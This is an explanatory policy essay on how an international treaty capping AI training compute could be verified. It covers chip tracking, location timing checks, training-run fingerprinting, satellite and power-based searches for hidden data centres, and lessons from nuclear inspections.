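An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 3.5×10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, therefore takes about 290,000 chip-days, or about 3,200 chips for 90 days. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the cluster needs about 4.5 megawatts. A 90-day run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ needs only about 320 chips and 0.45 megawatts, and a cheater willing to wait longer could use even fewer chips.

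| Size of run | Finished in 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 960 chips, 1.4 MW | 320 chips, 0.45 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 9,600 chips, 14 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 96,000 chips, 135 MW | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW |

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about 200 times as much as the 4.5-megawatt cluster. A gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s, and 1% of them could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in six weeks while the rest served customers. A state could therefore hide a run inside a huge declared site or in a small secret one. As chips improve, the same run needs less power every year.

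### Counting the chips

Chips are easiest to count during manufacturing. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip through packaging, shipping and installation. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would work today because nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

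China would also have to open its chip factories to inspectors, since they supply Huawei. A factory could cheat by overstating how many chips failed testing, so inspectors would need to check the discarded chips. Intermediaries can also deceive an honest manufacturer. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

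Companies already own millions of chips that no inspector has tracked. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could identify most of the other owners but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could do about 300 of the 90-day runs at once. Inspectors who know who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres.

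### Confirming where the chips are

An inspector can walk through a data centre and compare serial numbers with those declared. This method is well established, but a smuggler can prepare for the visit. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's auditors. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, after one of the men and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors still had to prove these allegations.

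In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) want inspectors to check that the machines run. For stronger proof, an inspector can have a chip answer a question using a secret key that its manufacturer built into it. They also want inspectors to arrive with little or no warning. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this American bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which would give a cheater time to move equipment.

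Video visits are cheaper. Staff carry a camera through the building while the inspector tells them which rack to open and gives them a code to hold up. But a state might be able to fake the video with AI. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would leave little time to bring a smuggled chip back. Owners would lose little work because data centres already swap out faulty chips.

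A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs the reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. If a chip meant for Singapore were in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

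A slow reply may mean only that the connection is poor. A quick reply is better evidence of a chip's location, but a state could extract the chip's key and put it in a decoy, or take over one of the timing servers. The method also can't find a chip that is still in its box. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, nevertheless favors it over video visits and mail-in checks, as long as inspectors follow up suspicious results in person. The report also says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

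Chip tracking is close to regular use. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, but Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will now require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would then have a year to require some form of location check on exported chips.

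A treaty would also have to cover chips that never leave the United States or China, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust timing servers that Nvidia ran.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, and later researchers have built on it. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The plan works like this:

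1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the copy changes.
2. The laboratory keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and saved versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips and ask the laboratory for the record behind each fingerprint.
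4. They re-run short stretches of the recorded training to check that it really produces those weights.

A secret run would leave fingerprints that no honest record could explain. The laboratory could try to hide the chips it had used, but inspectors need to find only one. If a share q of all chips took part and inspectors examine s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^s

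Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 3,200 of them, or 0.32%, for a secret run. Inspectors who examine 720 chips have a 90% chance of finding one that took part. To have the same chance with a run on 320 chips, they would have to examine about 7,200.

Shavit estimated that finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month, among ten million fast chips, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would require roughly 2,300. Fingerprints from before a run passed the limit don't show a violation, so the plan reliably catches only runs of at least about twice the limit.

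The plan also has technical gaps. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and a state with physical access to newer chips can probably defeat theirs. Inspectors would then have to look for physical damage. Researchers also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to distinguish it from AI work automatically. Re-running the training doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, because of small differences in how the hardware calculates, so a cheat could try to create a false record that falls within the margin of error.

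Baker and colleagues therefore propose six separate layers of checks: the chips' own security features, devices that copy the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle reveal a violation if the others failed.

Sensors let inspectors compare the work a laboratory declares with the total work its chips must have done. On a large site, this comparison has to be very precise. At a site with 700,000 H100s, a 2% error in the power readings could hide 14,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in three weeks. Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues say many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

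If the treaty restricts what models can do, inspectors also have to know that they are testing the right model, because a laboratory could hand over a weaker one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes ways to catch this but warns that today's chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state. It adds that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### Limiting the links between chips

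Chips that train one model together have to exchange corrections constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small separate groups. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within each group and only slow ones between groups.

A model with 100 billion parameters might learn from 17 trillion tokens, using 10 million tokens for each update to its weights. To finish in 90 days, the chips would have to complete an update about every five seconds. One full set of corrections is about 200 gigabytes and would take 27 minutes to cross a link of one gigabit per second, so ordinary training over such a link would be far too slow.

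But researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that groups of chips can train mostly on their own and exchange results only once every 500 updates. In this example, they would exchange results every 38 minutes, which the slow link could just handle. The researchers used far smaller models, so the method may work less well at this size. A cheat could also connect a faster cable after the inspectors left, unless the inspectors had sealed the equipment or installed cameras.

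### Searching for secret sites

Satellites find data centres largely by their cooling equipment. A site that draws 10 megawatts usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place next to a building of about 2,000 square metres. At one megawatt, a data centre can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

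Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the 4.5-megawatt cluster would probably escape notice. A cheat who wanted to finish the same run in a month would need 14 megawatts, which might be noticed.

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. One estimate is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. The same researchers estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. A state can also falsify the records or run the chips on its own generators.

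A side that wanted to cheat could hide the chips in a factory or on a military base. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as another hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model.

Whistleblowers might expose a site that satellites miss. If 100 people know about a secret run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If 20 people know, the chance falls to 33%. Reporting a government project can be dangerous. After the technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him and he spent 18 years in prison. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting employees who speak out, and a treaty could add private interviews and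 offers of asylum.

Governments can spy on each other without consent, but intelligence can be wrong, as it was in 2003 when the United States accused Iraq of hiding weapons of mass destruction. A government may also keep good evidence secret to protect its source.

A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. It says American courts would make American companies obey the agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. This doesn't prove that Beijing intends to cheat, but an American engineer could expose a violation much more safely than a Chinese one. The United States would therefore have good reason to insist on inspectors and monitoring devices inside Chinese data centres.

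### What counting chips misses

A server with eight H100s can do 10²² operations in about five weeks. Researchers could use a few such servers to look for better training methods. Inspectors who monitored only large clusters would never see this work. Even if they could see the logs from these servers, they might not recognize a good idea in them.

A state that steals the weights of a finished model doesn't need to train the model itself. The theft leaves no trace in a chip register, and the thief can run the model on far fewer chips than the developer used for training. Preventing such theft depends on security at the laboratories, which arms inspectors can do little to improve.

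A state could also spread one training run over many buildings. The 3,200 chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations could be split among 100 sites, each with 32 chips and drawing about 45 kilowatts, as much as a few dozen homes. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6×10²² operations, less than a hundredth of 10²⁵, so a much larger run of this kind is still unproven.

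### What nuclear inspectors do

New START let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base they wanted to see. At a missile base, they chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, and the treaty continued without them until it expired.

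Eighteen visits a year were enough partly because the treaty covered only about 50 declared sites in the two countries. If China had 300 data centres above 10 megawatts, 18 random visits would give each one a 6% chance of inspection in a year, and a 90-day training run would usually be over before anyone arrived. An AI treaty would therefore need instruments or inspectors on site all the time.

The IAEA comes closer to that. It makes roughly 3,000 field visits a year to nuclear plants and other sites, and leaves cameras and seals behind. Its inspectors mainly compare how much nuclear material a site has with the amount in its records. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aim to notice within a month if that much goes missing in a form that a bomb-maker could use quickly.

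Even honest accounts may not balance. In 2003 Japan said a plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over 25 years. It blamed measurement errors and waste, and later lowered the figure to 59 kilograms. Accounts based on a data centre's power meters would have the same problem. The amount of compute that is enough to build a superintelligence is also not fixed.

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, but they saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. Iraq was doing secret weapons work elsewhere at the same site, which the agency discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald blame the late discovery partly on the inspections' focus on declared facilities. The agency later began to consider everything it could learn about a country and gained wider access to undeclared places.

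Those changes didn't solve the problem of governments refusing to cooperate. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its account, but North Korea refused to let them see two suspicious sites. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

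The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University compared 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms treaties and suggested that AI might need a mixture of three kinds of inspection. The nuclear record supports a mixture, because inspectors, intelligence and laboratory tests each found violations that the others had missed.

### Inspecting without giving away secrets

An American laboratory would have to let Chinese inspectors near the weights, data and training methods that it most wants to protect. China would face the same problem, and either side could use an inspection to plan theft or sabotage. Giving inspectors less access would protect these secrets but make cheating easier.

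Hashes solve part of this. A laboratory can hand over a hash, or fingerprint, of its training data without revealing the data, and it can't later pretend that it used different data. To check the training calculation, the two governments could build and jointly guard a small computer cluster with no outside connection. The laboratory would load its records, the cluster would re-run part of the training, and inspectors would see only whether the result matched. Baker and colleagues say these clusters still need to be built.

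Neither government would trust a monitoring device the other had made. One solution is to build many identical devices and let each side pick some at random to take apart before installing the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recording can't by itself show whether the data centre's work was legal, and it doesn't help find secret sites. Someone could also avoid the recording by carrying data in or out on a hard drive.

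Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something similar with nuclear warheads. They developed equipment that would measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so inspectors would learn nothing about its design. The prototypes worked, but the governments never put them into use.

### What could start now, and who is paying

| What the two sides want to know | Available now | Still missing |
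|---|---|---|
| whether the other is building a very large data centre | satellites, permits, company records | very little |
| whether declared chips are at a declared site | inspectors, serial numbers, early location checks | location checks that both sides trust |
| whether a site has stopped computing | power cuts, seals, cameras | very little |
| whether a working site is obeying a limit | inspectors, interviews, rough power records | tested devices and jointly guarded clusters |
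| whether a few hundred chips are hidden elsewhere | spies and whistleblowers | any dependable method |

With these tools, inspectors could check a complete shutdown of a data centre much sooner than they could check a limit on what it does. But a treaty that let companies keep serving customers would leave most data centres running. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that checking limits on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues also found plausible answers to every problem they identified, though many of those answers are still only designs.

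The money so far seems small for that task. Nvidia is paying for its own location software. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau that enforces export controls, but that would cover all of the bureau's work. Philanthropists have paid for some of the work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports, held a 2024 grant round for tamper-resistant devices that enforce rules on AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest government safety institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA as possible funders. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* notes that the July letter from people at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The US and Chinese governments have not announced a joint programme to build such tools.

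The nuclear test ban shows why it matters to begin research on verification before the final negotiations. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning for AI from the dispute over inspections that kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. At the time, seismologists could not reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes. The United States had begun a large research programme on the problem only a few years earlier, and eventually paid for about 120 seismic stations around the world. The stations helped make much smaller explosions detectable, but too late for the negotiators, and underground testing continued for decades.
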